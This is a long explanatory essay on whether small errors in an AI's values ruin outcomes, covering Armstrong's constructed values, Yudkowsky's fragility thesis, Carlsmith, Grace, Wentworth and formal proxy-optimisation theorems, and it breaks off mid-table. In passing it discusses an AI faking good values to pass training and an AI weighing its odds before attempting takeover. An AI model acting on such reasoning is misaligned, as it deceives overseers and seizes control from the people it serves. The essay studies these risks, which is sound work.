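# Fragility of value and good-enough standards for constructed human values

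## What does it mean for values to be constructed, fragile or specified well enough?

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, disagree about how closely a powerful system's goals must match human values for the results to be acceptable. Some hold that the match must be nearly exact, because a strong enough system would push any small error to its limit. This thesis is called *fragility of value*. Others, including the mathematician Stuart Armstrong, hold that people's values are too incomplete and contradictory for an exact match to exist. They think someone has to build a usable set of values from people's existing preferences, and that the result need only be good enough.

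### One person, two wishes

Suppose Ana looks after her elderly father at home. She wants to be happy, and she wants others to respect her choices. These wishes are usually compatible, but this month they conflict because she has decided to do all the nursing herself and it is making her miserable. An AI system runs the household's money and appointments. It could move her father to a nursing home against her will, carry out her plan exactly, or carry out the plan and hire a nurse for weekends, which Ana would grumble about and then accept.

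What an AI does depends on its *value specification*, meaning whatever fixes the goals it pursues. That might be a rule a programmer wrote, a reward the system learned to seek in training, or a *utility function*, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. To *optimise* a utility function is to search for the outcome with the highest number.

In a post titled *very different very adequate outcomes*, Armstrong wrote down a utility function for this kind of conflict:

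U(q) = q·Uₚ + (1 − q)·Uₕ

Here Uₚ scores an outcome by how well it fits the person's preferences, Uₕ scores it by the pleasure they feel, and q, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on preferences. With made-up scores out of 10 for Ana, the result depends only on q.

| Outcome | Choices respected (Uₚ) | Happiness (Uₕ) | U at q = 0.2 | U at q = 0.5 | U at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing home | 2 | 9 | **7.6** | 5.5 | 3.4 |
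| Ana's plan to the letter | 9 | 4 | 5.0 | 6.5 | **8.0** |
| Plan plus weekend nurse | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | **7.0** | 7.0 |

An AI that maximises U(q) picks the nursing home when q is below about 0.29, hires the weekend nurse when q is between about 0.29 and 0.6, and follows Ana's plan to the letter when q is above 0.6.

Moral philosophers debated the two ends of this scale long before anyone thought of building it into a machine. Hedonistic utilitarians count only happiness, while preference utilitarians count only the satisfaction of preferences. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* credits the preference view with a better account of individual autonomy, but lists people who choose irrationally as a difficulty for it. Armstrong has a similar worry about a q close to 1, because a depressed person can be miserable and still unwilling to choose anything else.

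A programmer could set q by guessing. The alternative is *value learning*, in which the AI infers what people value from evidence, most often their behaviour. Its best-studied form is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and works back to a reward function, a rule that scores actions, that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high score.

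### Why watching Ana does not settle what she wants

Every evening Ana could leave her father with a neighbour and go out, but she stays in. It seems natural to conclude that she prefers staying in.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the conclusion needs more than the evenings. They split a person into two hidden parts. The reward function R holds what the person wants. The *planner* p turns wants into actions, and it contains all the person's good sense, habits and biases. An observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation, and any pair with p(R) = π fits the evidence perfectly. Two pairs that fit Ana:

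- R gives staying in 1 and going out 0, and p picks the action with the highest reward. Ana stays in.
- R gives staying in −1 and going out 0, and p picks the action with the lowest reward. Ana stays in.

An AI built on the first line would protect her evenings at home, while one built on the second would push her to go out. More observation can't distinguish the two, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They also prove that *any* reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward and output the observed behaviour. Whatever the AI then does, there is some reward function it cannot rule out under which its regret (the value lost compared with the best it could have done) is at least half the worst regret possible.

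The second line about Ana is absurd, but a preference for simple explanations would not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. By that measure, the absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit. Turning a sensible pair into its opposite takes two minus signs, so the two have about the same length. The sensible pair is probably longer than the absurd ones built straight from the behaviour, because it must record how strong each human bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim as a conjecture with qualitative support. For instance, people's judgements of what counts as rational differ between cultures, and experimenters have argued some people into reversing theirs.

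The pairs that would cause problems for a real system are more plausible. Perhaps Ana wants above all to keep faith with her father and chooses well, or perhaps she wants to be happy and guilt distorts her choices. The same evenings fit both readings, but the first supports a high q and the second a low one.

Readers commenting on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a plain-language version of the result, questioned how much it matters in practice. One described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought a single ordinary example like that was enough to discard the reward functions in Armstrong's list of absurd pairs, and that a large set of examples would discard most of the remaining harmful ones. Armstrong replied that ruling out any particular reward function is easy, but that a great many remain, many of them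 simpler than the reasonable one, so whoever keeps adding examples is in effect writing the answer by hand. Both accept that inferring values from behaviour requires added assumptions, but they disagree over whether common sense supplies enough of them, and neither had a working system to support his view. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people read one another's wishes all the time and often agree. On their account, this must mean that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs not learned from observation about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

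In the 1990s, economists who estimate preferences from choices met a milder form of the problem, which arises even when people choose well. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour alone determines the reward function only up to an added term that depends on the person's situation. Reward functions that differ only by such a term lead to the same choices. Irrationality makes the problem worse because the rival explanations then call for different actions. Later researchers have improved the inference by modelling people's mistakes explicitly. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), several of those methods assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed over time. That assumption presumably doesn't hold for Ana, who is only a few months into nursing and still learning.

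### Discovered values and constructed values

Someone could accept all of this and still think that Ana has true values. Her brain might hold a definite weighting of happiness against autonomy that her evenings don't reveal but better instruments would detect. On this view, values are *discovered*. A correct q exists, and a specification's error is its distance from it.

The opposing picture also needs the claim that, for much of what matters, Ana contains no such fact, and the result about behaviour does not prove this. In an interview for the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, Armstrong called human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined. He thought the first three fairly easy to deal with, but the last is hard because most situations combine features that people have only judged separately. His example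 was a dubious politician who wins an election and then turns authoritarian. Voters know they should resist tyranny and accept the results of democracy, but this case involves both. Similarly, Ana has opinions about neighbours and nurses but none about a pill that would make her glad to see her father in a nursing home, because she has never considered one.

If nothing in Ana settles the matter, somebody has to apply a procedure to her partial preferences. The resulting values are *constructed*, and each result is called a *synthesis*. Roughly, Armstrong's procedure weights the partial preferences and adds them up. Constructivism in moral philosophy is a related family of theories.

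An exchange between Armstrong and a reader under *very different very adequate outcomes* shows that whether an outcome seems adequate can depend on whether there is a correct utility function to measure it against. The reader supposed that Uₚ is the correct utility function and that lowering q from 1 to 0.05 halves it. He said this loss would equal a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, which nobody would call adequate. Armstrong answered that people have a bit of Uₚ and a bit of Uₕ in them, that no particular value of q is the true one, and that one can judge a choice of q only by the rest of what people care about.

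Given that denial, he needs some other test of success. The usual candidate is a *good-enough standard*, which a synthesis passes if its outcomes are acceptable, even if they are not the best possible. The *margin for error* is then how far a specification can depart from its standard before outcomes become unacceptable. In Ana's table, suppose an acceptable outcome must score at least 5 on both scales. Only the weekend nurse passes, so q has to lie between about 0.29 and 0.6. If a score of 3 on each scale is enough, any q above 0.29 passes. The width of the margin depends on how demanding the standard is as well as on the values themselves.

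### The two theses

The fragility thesis is the claim that strongly optimising slightly wrong values produces outcomes of little or no worth. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe this as a common fear in AI safety. They state it in terms of a *proxy*, the value function an AI optimises in place of the intended one.

According to the good-enough thesis, many different syntheses of people's preferences lead to acceptable outcomes, so constructing any one of them is enough. Armstrong does not claim that every synthesis is acceptable. He calls a q close to 0 a clear disaster, because people would then be content but have no say in anything.

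Ana's table shows how the two conflict if we add a fourth outcome that only a very powerful search would find, a drug that keeps her in bliss and unable to choose anything. The drug scores 0 for respected choices and 100 for happiness. It now ranks first for every q below about 0.91, and the weekend nurse never does. Alignment researchers use the term *extreme optimisation* for a search that finds whichever outcome scores highest on the specification, however unusual. If happiness is capped at 10 again, the drug ranks first only when q is below 0.3, and the nurse ranks first for nearly all the values of q that she did before the drug was added. The same weights can therefore be safe or ruinous, depending on the shape of the scales and how powerful the search is.

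### Complexity is a separate claim

Many disputes about the fragility of value are partly about the *complexity of value*, the thesis that no short description captures what people care about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that did much to spread both ideas, lists them separately in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). Complexity concerns length, since even an idealised version of human preferences would take a lot of information to write down. Fragility concerns how much a mistake matters. MIRI illustrates it with a telephone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach a person who is 90% similar to the one they wanted. Other writers have been less careful. The old LessWrong Wiki covered both theses on its *Complexity of value* page and automatically redirected readers who looked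 up fragility to that page.

Complexity and fragility don't imply each other. A photograph takes millions of numbers to describe, but it is still recognisable if a tenth of them are lost. The telephone number 111 111 1111 takes only a few words to describe, but dialling one digit wrong reaches a stranger. Evidence that an AI has learned a lot about human values therefore weakens the worry that values are too complicated to convey, but it doesn't settle what happens when a powerful system optimises the part it got wrong.

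MIRI's entry on fragility also compares the task to clearing a threshold, as opposed to collecting one 10% improvement after another. Armstrong wants a threshold too, but they disagree about how hard it is to clear, and three questions bear on that. The first is whether small errors in values really ruin outcomes, and how strong the optimisation must be before they do. The second is whether constructing values, when there is no correct answer to find, widens or narrows the margin for error. MIRI allowed that if an AI worked out its values by idealising people's own ways of deciding, small differences between well-meaning teams of builders might not matter much. The third is whether disaster is easier to specify than value, so that an AI could reliably keep Ana off the drug without anyone having settled her q.

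## Why would a small error in an AI's values ruin the outcome?

The fragility thesis takes its name from *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 blog post by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. He claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it are inherited in detail from human morals and what he called metamorals, roughly the standards people use to revise their morals. The post gives his conclusion, a few thought experiments and some short replies to objections. It doesn't set out the full argument, which Yudkowsky said rested on three-quarters of everything he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

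He would have welcomed a galaxy of strange beings unlike himself, whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thought such a galaxy would exist only if something that valued variety and experience worked to create it. Otherwise he expected the future to be dull, and his usual example was a universe covered in paperclips.

### One missing component

Yudkowsky argued that human values have several components that can't substitute for one another. He described three minds that each have nearly all of these components but lack one. The first has no sense of boredom, by which he meant the wish not to do the same thing over and over, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. The second pursues the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it hasn't. The third makes real discoveries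 but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure that this third mind is possible.

An AI whose values lack one component of human values will tend to eliminate that component, not just neglect it mildly. For example, any new experience takes up time that the best one could have filled, so an optimiser that gives variety no weight has no reason to include any. How hard the AI has to be optimising is less clear. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, finds the original post ambiguous on this and thinks that many of its applications to AI risk assume an extreme amount of optimisation.

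The short post *On the fragility of values* contains a toy model of the same step. A utility function has a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and its value equals the lowest component, so none can be neglected. Someone then copies the function into an AI but leaves out autonomy. For illustration, suppose the AI has 100 units of resources and each unit raises one component by 1. With the right function, the AI spends 1 unit on each component. The table shows what it does with three wrong functions. In the last row, real value is the sum of the square roots of the components, so doing well on one can make up for doing badly on another.

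| How the real values combine | The AI's error | Units for autonomy | Units for each other component | Share of the best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest component counts | Leaves autonomy out | 0 | 1.01 | 0% |
| Lowest component counts | Counts autonomy double | 0.50 | 1.005 | 50% |
| Sum of square roots | Leaves autonomy out | 0 | 1.01 | 99.5% |

In the top row, the AI gains about 1% on its own measure and people lose everything. According to the post, values are fragile while someone is writing them down, because an omission can be fatal, but reasonably robust once they are in a utility function. The middle row loosely fits this view, since a wrong weight does serious damage but still leaves people with something.

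The bottom row has the same omission as the top row but almost no loss, so the damage from an omission depends heavily on how real human values combine. Yudkowsky wrote that a universe with nobody to witness it might as well not exist, which treats consciousness the way the top row treats autonomy. He also wrote that only some omissions are fatal. To identify those, he relies on readers' reactions to the thought experiments, and reactions differ. For example, Carlsmith has friends who would accept a universe that repeats the best experience forever.

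The last step in the argument is that nothing restores the missing component. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not correct its own utility function, because a function is mistaken only relative to some standard, and the only physical record of the standard people have in mind is in human brains. A paperclip maximiser would decide whether to adopt a taste for variety by how many paperclips the change would produce. Similarly, if the household AI put Ana on the bliss drug, she could no longer ask to come off it, and an AI that counts only her happiness would have no reason to stop. This step assumes that people can no longer intervene by the time the error shows, and much of the later disagreement is about that assumption.

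### Would a capable AI get bored anyway?

Boredom evolved in humans, presumably because it was useful. Any agent has to divide its effort between trying new things and exploiting the best thing it has found so far. So perhaps any mind that succeeds in the world will get bored and explore, even if its programmers forgot to include boredom. A mathematician who read the post pointed out that fruit flies and coast guards both search by Lévy flights, which combine many short moves with an occasional long jump, because that pattern is mathematically advantageous.

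Yudkowsky addressed this objection in *In Praise of Boredom*. He agreed that a paperclip maximiser would explore, putting some resources into finding better ways to make paperclips while repeatedly using the best method it had. But research has diminishing returns. Suppose a day of research reduces production by 1,000 paperclips and raises later output by 1 paperclip a day. The research increases the total only if more than 1,000 days remain. Once the easy improvements are gone and a day of research adds only a thousandth of a paperclip a day, more than a million days must remain. The AI therefore spends less and less time on research and eventually does almost nothing but make paperclips.

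Human boredom doesn't fade in this way. People want a steady supply of new things to learn even when learning them brings no other benefit, which makes novelty what Yudkowsky calls a *terminal* value for them. For the paperclip maximiser it is *instrumental*, useful only as a means. I think this answers the objection. Lévy flights are a good way to search while there is something left to find, but they don't make an agent keep searching afterwards.

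Yudkowsky's own examples leave some room for a sense of boredom that differs from ours. He imagined aliens with no taste for novelty, who might spend their whole civilisation replaying the most exciting level of the best video game. Other aliens might count a game as new if its pixels were a slightly different shade, and their lives would look just as repetitive to us. But if aliens had a sense of boredom similar enough to ours, he thought, our civilisation and theirs would find each other worth visiting. He also wrote that people might want to befriend a species that had independently evolved just a few qualities, with sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of the list. That standard is demanding, but it falls well short of requiring an exact copy of human values. One reader doubted that even humans share Yudkowsky's version of boredom, since plenty of people happily play the same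 racing game thousands of times.

### When two measures part company

Elsewhere Yudkowsky made a stronger claim, which Carlsmith quotes. He said that if an exact specification of worthwhile happiness were 1,000 bytes long, about a long paragraph, and you started to mutate it, the value an AI creates from it would fall off rapidly. The thought experiments don't support this, because each removes a whole component, while a mutated specification might keep every component and get each one slightly wrong.

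The closest thing Carlsmith has found to a formal argument that a small error in an AI's values would ruin the outcome is *extremal Goodhart*. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. The extremal version concerns what happens when the measure reaches extreme values.

1. People give an AI a proxy V that resembles their real utility function U. Among the outcomes they have met or imagined, a high V goes with a high U.
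2. Extreme optimisation searches a vastly larger space, and most of it resembles nothing that anyone has met.
3. In that larger space the correlation breaks down, so the fact that an outcome has the highest V is no evidence about its U.
4. The outcome the AI picks should then be worth about as much as a random one. In symbols, E[U(x\*)] ≈ E[U(x)], where x\* is the outcome with the highest V and x is a random outcome.
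5. To most people, a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing.

An AI could judge Ana's week by how cheerful her messages to her sister are. Cheerful messages are a decent sign of a good week while the AI can only book nurses and taxis, but if it can also write the messages itself, they are no longer evidence of how her week went.

Carlsmith borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander to show the same effect in moral philosophy, where theories that agree in ordinary cases diverge in extreme ones. Alexander compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then split, with one going to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all agree about giving to charity. But Alexander thinks that at the extreme, the utilitarian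 would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer would sing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

The argument depends most on step 3, which is also its least secure step. Carlsmith doesn't regard the argument as airtight, and says its defenders would need to explain much better when and why the correlation breaks down. If V is close to U for every outcome, including the strange ones, the correlation holds, and the best outcome by V must be nearly as good by U as any outcome could be. But step 1 assumes only that V resembles U on familiar cases, which is a much weaker condition and doesn't make extreme optimisation safe.

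### Small by what measure?

In 2019 Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, doubted that any error, however small, in a description of human values would lose everything. Her first reason was that in all the standard examples, someone writes down human values by hand and leaves one out entirely. Values that an AI learned would be wrong in other ways, which she suspected would do less harm, much as a computer-generated face is more likely to look slightly odd than to lack nostrils.

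Grace also thought the argument assumed that an AI seizes control suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems instead gradually become a large part of the world, and people can keep modifying them, the outcome depends on how fast the errors push things off course compared with how fast people can correct them. She pointed out that the world already has many agents whose aims don't match broad human values, such as corporations and political movements, and that laws and social pressure keep pulling them back. She thought that even an AI whose somewhat wrong values became permanent might produce a utopia that people would recognise as wonderful, though not the best one possible. She described all this as an account of her own confusion, and said these were empirical questions on which she had seen little work.

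I think two of the replies seriously weaken Grace's case. One reader observed that today's badly behaved agents are limited by rivals of similar strength, which would not be true of an AI more powerful than everyone else combined. Another argued that an AI could learn to fake good values to get through training. Training would then no longer pull its real goals towards the intended ones, and the error might be too large for Grace's question about small errors to apply.

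The most popular reply came from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, who said that nobody knows how to measure the distance between two descriptions of value. Two descriptions that seem close to a person may be far apart in the way an AI represents the world, and the reverse. Values may not be very fragile when distance is measured by people's own sense of similarity, but nobody can specify that measure, and value is fragile under many mathematically simple ones. For example, counting altered characters is a very simple measure, and by that count a flipped minus sign in the 1,000-byte specification is a tiny error, but it makes the AI pursue the worst outcome instead of the best. So the claim about mutations may well be true for errors measured in characters, but learned values go wrong in other ways.

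Another commenter replied that machine learning is good at picking up measures of similarity. Wentworth didn't dispute that AI systems would get very good at predicting images, but he doubted that their concepts would match human ones, and above all that anyone could check. The commenter was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth thought that a prediction nobody can verify is useless for safety. Even if it were right, it wouldn't help someone decide whether to switch the system on. He compared the problem to building the world's largest bridge, where a competent engineer would not be satisfied by a record of smaller bridges that stayed up.

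### Fragility as a sensitivity

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, reviewed the discussion and thought that people were arguing about an incomplete claim. He treats fragility as a *sensitivity*, meaning how much worse the outcome gets when something about the starting point changes. The answer depends on what changes and on how events unfold from there. Altering the utility function of a superintelligent maximiser, for example, is a different change from altering the training of a system that learns about values. The same flawed picture of human values may be disastrous in a system that maximises but tolerable in one that stops well short of the maximum.

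Turner also thought that people had read too much into Yudkowsky's original claim, which does not mention maximisers. The claim is about what steers the future, whether that is an AI, humanity or a combination. His simplest argument for it was that a decent world uses resources that could serve many other purposes, most of which leave people out. An AI that lets people keep steering would satisfy the claim without having their values built into it.

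In the comments Turner and Wentworth settled on a way to write this down. Let u be the real utility function, u′ the slightly wrong one and W the set of outcomes the AI can bring about. If w′ is the outcome in W with the highest u′, the damage is

loss = (highest value of u in W) − u(w′)

So fragility depends on W as well as on the gap between u and u′. For instance, adding the bliss drug to Ana's options changed what the AI chose, although its utility function stayed the same.

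Wentworth added a rough picture of when the loss stays small. Moving away from the best outcome matters a great deal in some directions, such as Ana having less and less say, and hardly at all in others, such as the colour of the nurse's car. If W only allows movement in directions that hardly matter, anything the AI can reach is nearly as good as the best outcome. Wentworth said his picture had a very long list of problems, and Turner wasn't sure there were good theorems to find.

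### Three claims that travel together

Carlsmith (2024) defines fragility in terms of two agents whose *values on reflection*, the ones they would endorse after ideal thought and information, differ slightly. Value is fragile if a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will, by default, be worth little by the other's.

Even if value is fragile, a wide range of starting points might lead to the same values on reflection. Carlsmith's best guess is that small variations on a single person would often converge. In that case, an AI that started near human values and reflected as people do might be safe, while an AI that maximised its initial values without reflecting further would not. Carlsmith also regards extreme optimisation by powerful agents as a substantial assumption, because an agent can have preferences without maximising any utility function. He points to a small literature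 on AI systems that deliberately hold back from extreme optimisation.

He also gives counterexamples to the claim that value is always fragile. An agent that wants to make at least one paperclip would be fully satisfied with the ideal universe of an agent that wants to maximise paperclips, but not vice versa. Fragility can therefore hold in only one direction. People whose main concern is to prevent suffering are a second exception. They would object little to a universe of paperclips or bare rock, since nothing in it suffers, and so step 5 of the Goodhart argument fails for them.

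The exception that matters most for AI is what Carlsmith calls niceness. If an agent gives some weight to how things go by your values, then its optimisation also promotes your values. The weight has to be large enough to affect what the agent does, since someone who wishes ants well in principle may still never act on it. Satisfying your values also has to take fairly few resources, and the agent has to know how to do it without mixing in its own preferences. Because of these exceptions, fragility doesn't hold for all value systems, but the errors AI developers are likely to make may not be among them.

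Carlsmith thinks that the paperclip example has made fragility look more obvious than it is. Paperclips are very far from human values, so even a mild pursuit of them leaves people with almost nothing. The example also assumes that the AI's appetite grows in proportion to its resources, that it cares about the whole of the future, and that it wants only one kind of thing. A more realistic case is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, which are common aims for AI assistants, but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. It might, for instance, count an answer as honest whenever each sentence in it is true, even if the whole misleads. On most requests, it would behave much like a properly honest assistant. It would behave differently where misleading but true answers are unusually useful, and a more powerful search would find more such cases. Carlsmith thinks that the two would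 diverge only under somewhat extreme conditions, and that nobody has worked out how extreme.

Having many AIs with different slightly wrong values might not help either, since the result could be what Carlsmith describes as a universe of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks. Matthew Barnett disagreed in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He pointed out that a completely selfish person has different values from everyone else on Earth and far less power, yet still does fairly well because laws and moral norms leave individuals some resources and room to act. Barnett hopes misaligned AIs will treat humans the same way. His example shows that people can survive great differences in values and power, but it relies on the stronger side choosing to leave the weaker side something, which is close to the niceness Carlsmith already lists as an exception.

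### From a slight error to a catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the argument that AI systems with all sorts of goals would find power useful, seek it, and so disempower humanity. One common version assumes that developers will deploy misaligned systems. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but in this weak sense even an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned.

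A catastrophe needs much more than a small error in values. Thorstad describes two kinds of error that could be large enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the AI counts the disempowerment of humanity as far less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, the AI values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of that goal outweighs disempowerment. He finds that the usual evidence, in which AI systems pursue a mistaken reward or carry a goal wrongly into new situations, doesn't show errors this large.

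With enough resources, though, the AI could sacrifice everything else for green tea. Let its utility be W + 0.001·T, where W is human welfare, capped at 100, and T is the number of cups of green tea that people drink. In Ana's household, ten cups a day add 0.01, and nobody would notice the error. With a planet's resources, the AI would give up all 100 points of welfare once the resources behind them could supply more than 100,000 extra cups, presumably to people who did little but drink tea. If the tea term is also capped, say at 1 point, the AI will never give up more than 1 point of welfare for tea. The weight on tea is the same in both versions, so a small error may or may not be dangerous. Thorstad is right that going from "small" to "dangerous" needs its own argument.

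He also doubts that capable systems would take a badly worded goal literally. When he told OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The answer shows that the model understood what a reasonable person would mean by the request. But it's weak evidence about what a system would do under heavy optimisation, because a model can describe the right values without pursuing them.

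Carlsmith adds that when takeover is very easy, fragility is not what makes it likely, because an AI that expected to get 99% of what it values in a world run by humans could still gain the last 1% by seizing control. Fragility matters more when a takeover might fail. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and a world that humans go on running at h. If nothing else holds it back, it expects to gain by trying whenever its chance of success is greater than h. At h = 0.99 it would need to be almost certain of winning, whereas at h = 0.05 a one-in-ten chance would be enough. If fragility holds in both directions, a future that humans have optimised is nearly worthless to the AI, so h is low.

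Carlsmith finds it a little strange to imagine AI systems reasoning in such philosophical terms, but he expects that clever enough ones would recognise the point if it were true. People could also raise h deliberately by credibly committing to share power and to leave AI systems some of what they value.

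## What do mathematical models prove about small errors?

John Wentworth objected to Katja Grace that nobody knows how to measure the distance between two descriptions of value. A mathematical model avoids this problem by fixing a measure in advance, and its results depend heavily on the measure its builders choose.

The most reassuring result uses a very strict measure. Let U(x) be the real value of an outcome x, and V(x) the value that the AI's proxy gives it. Suppose V and U differ by at most a small number ε on every possible outcome. Let x\* be the AI's choice, the outcome with the highest V, and let y be the outcome that is really best. Then:

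1. U(x\*) ≥ V(x\*) − ε, because V overrates x\* by at most ε.
2. V(x\*) ≥ V(y), because the AI picks the outcome with the highest V.
3. V(y) ≥ U(y) − ε, because V underrates y by at most ε.

Together these give U(x\*) ≥ U(y) − 2ε, so the AI's choice is worth at most 2ε less than the best outcome. If the household AI is never wrong by more than 0.1 on a ten-point scale of how well things go for Ana, she loses at most 0.2 points. The bound doesn't depend on how powerful the search is, so even extreme optimisation does little harm here.

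The condition is hard to meet because it covers every outcome, including those nobody has imagined. Tests cover only sampled outcomes, so they support only the weaker claim that V is close to U on average or on most outcomes. That doesn't guarantee that the AI will choose well. Suppose there are a million outcomes, and V rates all of them correctly except the worst, which it rates highest. On a ten-point scale the average error is about 0.00001 points, yet an AI that finds the highest V picks the worst outcome.

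### One wrong rating in a million

Cross and colleagues turn this observation into theorems. In their model, researchers train an AI until its value function passes some test of similarity to people's values, then let it optimise the world. The theorems concern whether a function can pass the test and still lead to disaster when optimised.

In this model, an *optimiser* is a rule that takes a value function, a starting probability for every state of the world, and a number k for optimising power, and returns new probabilities. At k = 0 nothing changes. As k rises, the average value of the world, measured by the AI's own value function, never falls. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability collects on states that the AI rates close to its maximum. For example, the Boltzmann optimiser multiplies the starting probability p(x) of each state by e^(k·V(x)) and then rescales the results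 to add up to 1.

A proxy is *η-catastrophic* if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser, the average real value of the world ends up at or below η as k grows without limit. If η is the lowest real value of any state, the proxy is called *catastrophic*. A proxy that leads some optimisers to disaster and others to a good outcome doesn't qualify.

Their simplest world has a finite number of states, N, each with a value from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable). The AI passes the test if it misrates at most a share β of the states. Theorem 4.1 shows that if people regard no state as perfect, so that every real value is below 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever β is at least 1/N. The proof takes the correct ratings and changes the worst state's rating to 1. A test with β below 1/N would allow no wrong ratings.

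Their illustration is a railway junction where an AI controls two switches and two trains are approaching.

| Setting | Real value | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One wrong rating out of four is a large share, but the share shrinks quickly as the railway grows. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings. Suppose a quarter of them are worth 0.9, a quarter 0.7, a quarter 0.4 and a quarter nothing, and the AI is right about all of them except one crash, which it rates 1. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts with every setting equally likely produces these averages:

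| Optimising power k | Chance of the misrated crash | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0% | 0.50 |
| 10 | about 0% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.06% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.83 |
| 125 | 51% | 0.44 |
| 150 | 93% | 0.07 |

Up to about k = 50, extra power makes the railway run better, so someone watching it would have no reason to worry. The average then collapses, and having more settings delays this only slightly. With a thousand times as many settings and still only one wrong rating, the halfway point moves from about k = 125 to about k = 194.

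People who are easier to please seem to be better protected against small errors. Under Theorem 4.2, if people regard m states as perfect (worth exactly 1) and their ratings take at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least m + 1 states. It must underrate every perfect state, because otherwise some optimiser could settle on one of them, and it must overrate a worst state. If a tenth of all states were perfect, a catastrophic proxy would have to be wrong about more than a tenth of all states.

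However, much of this protection comes from the definitions. Ratings can't go above 1, so a crash that the AI wrongly rates 1 only ties with the perfect settings. The AI might still choose the crash, and the only reason the proxy doesn't count as "catastrophic" is that a different optimiser would have chosen something else. If people valued the best settings at 0.99 instead of 1, a single error would again be enough to make the proxy catastrophic.

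### A spike too thin to find

The second model describes the world by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Value functions are continuous, meaning that they never jump, and each reaches both 0 and 1 somewhere. A proxy V passes the test if it differs from the true value function U by more than a tolerance α on less than a share β of the states that the testers sample. Cross and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that for every U, however small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes.

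The proof builds one:

1. Start with U and flatten its extremes slightly, so that no value is below λ or above 1 − λ, where λ is at most half of α. The changes stay within the tolerance.
2. Find a state b that is worth 0 to people. In a small ball around b, let the rating climb smoothly until it reaches 1 at b itself.
3. Do the reverse around some other state, so that the function also reaches 0, as the model requires.
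4. Shrink both balls until less than β of the testers' samples fall inside them.

The AI now rates only state b as 1. As the AI's power grows, the probability concentrates around b, where the real value is close to 0.

With α = 0.1 and β = 1%, and a world described by a single number that testers sample evenly, each spike could take up 0.4% of the line. In worlds with more dimensions, the spikes don't need to be narrow. A ball of radius 0.1 inside a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 fills about one four-billionth of the cube, so someone who sampled a billion states at random would probably miss it. Making sure that the test always includes the worst state wouldn't help much. The AI would have to rate that state correctly, but the spike could be right beside it, on a state worth only slightly more than nothing.

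Spikes would be easier to rule out if values could change only gradually. Suppose that moving a distance d through the cube never changes the gap between V and U by more than d. If the gap exceeded the tolerance by 0.1 at some state, it would exceed the tolerance throughout a ball of radius 0.1 around that state. A test strict enough to detect every such ball would limit the gap everywhere, and the 2ε bound would apply again. In ten dimensions, however, that test would need a β of one in four billion or less, and β would have to shrink further with each added dimension. Being close on most outcomes can therefore guarantee being close on all of them, but no ordinary test could be strict enough to provide that guarantee in a world as complicated as ours.

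### Leaving something out

A more familiar error than the spike is to leave out something that is hard to measure, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiments. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI whose proxy counts only some of the attributes that people care about. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the AI can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

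Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the platform's real value is the sum of the four. Resources limit the sum of their squares to 100. The last two attributes are difficult to measure, so the proxy counts only the first two. With made-up starting values, and assuming that no attribute can fall below 0, optimisation goes like this:

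| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Real value |
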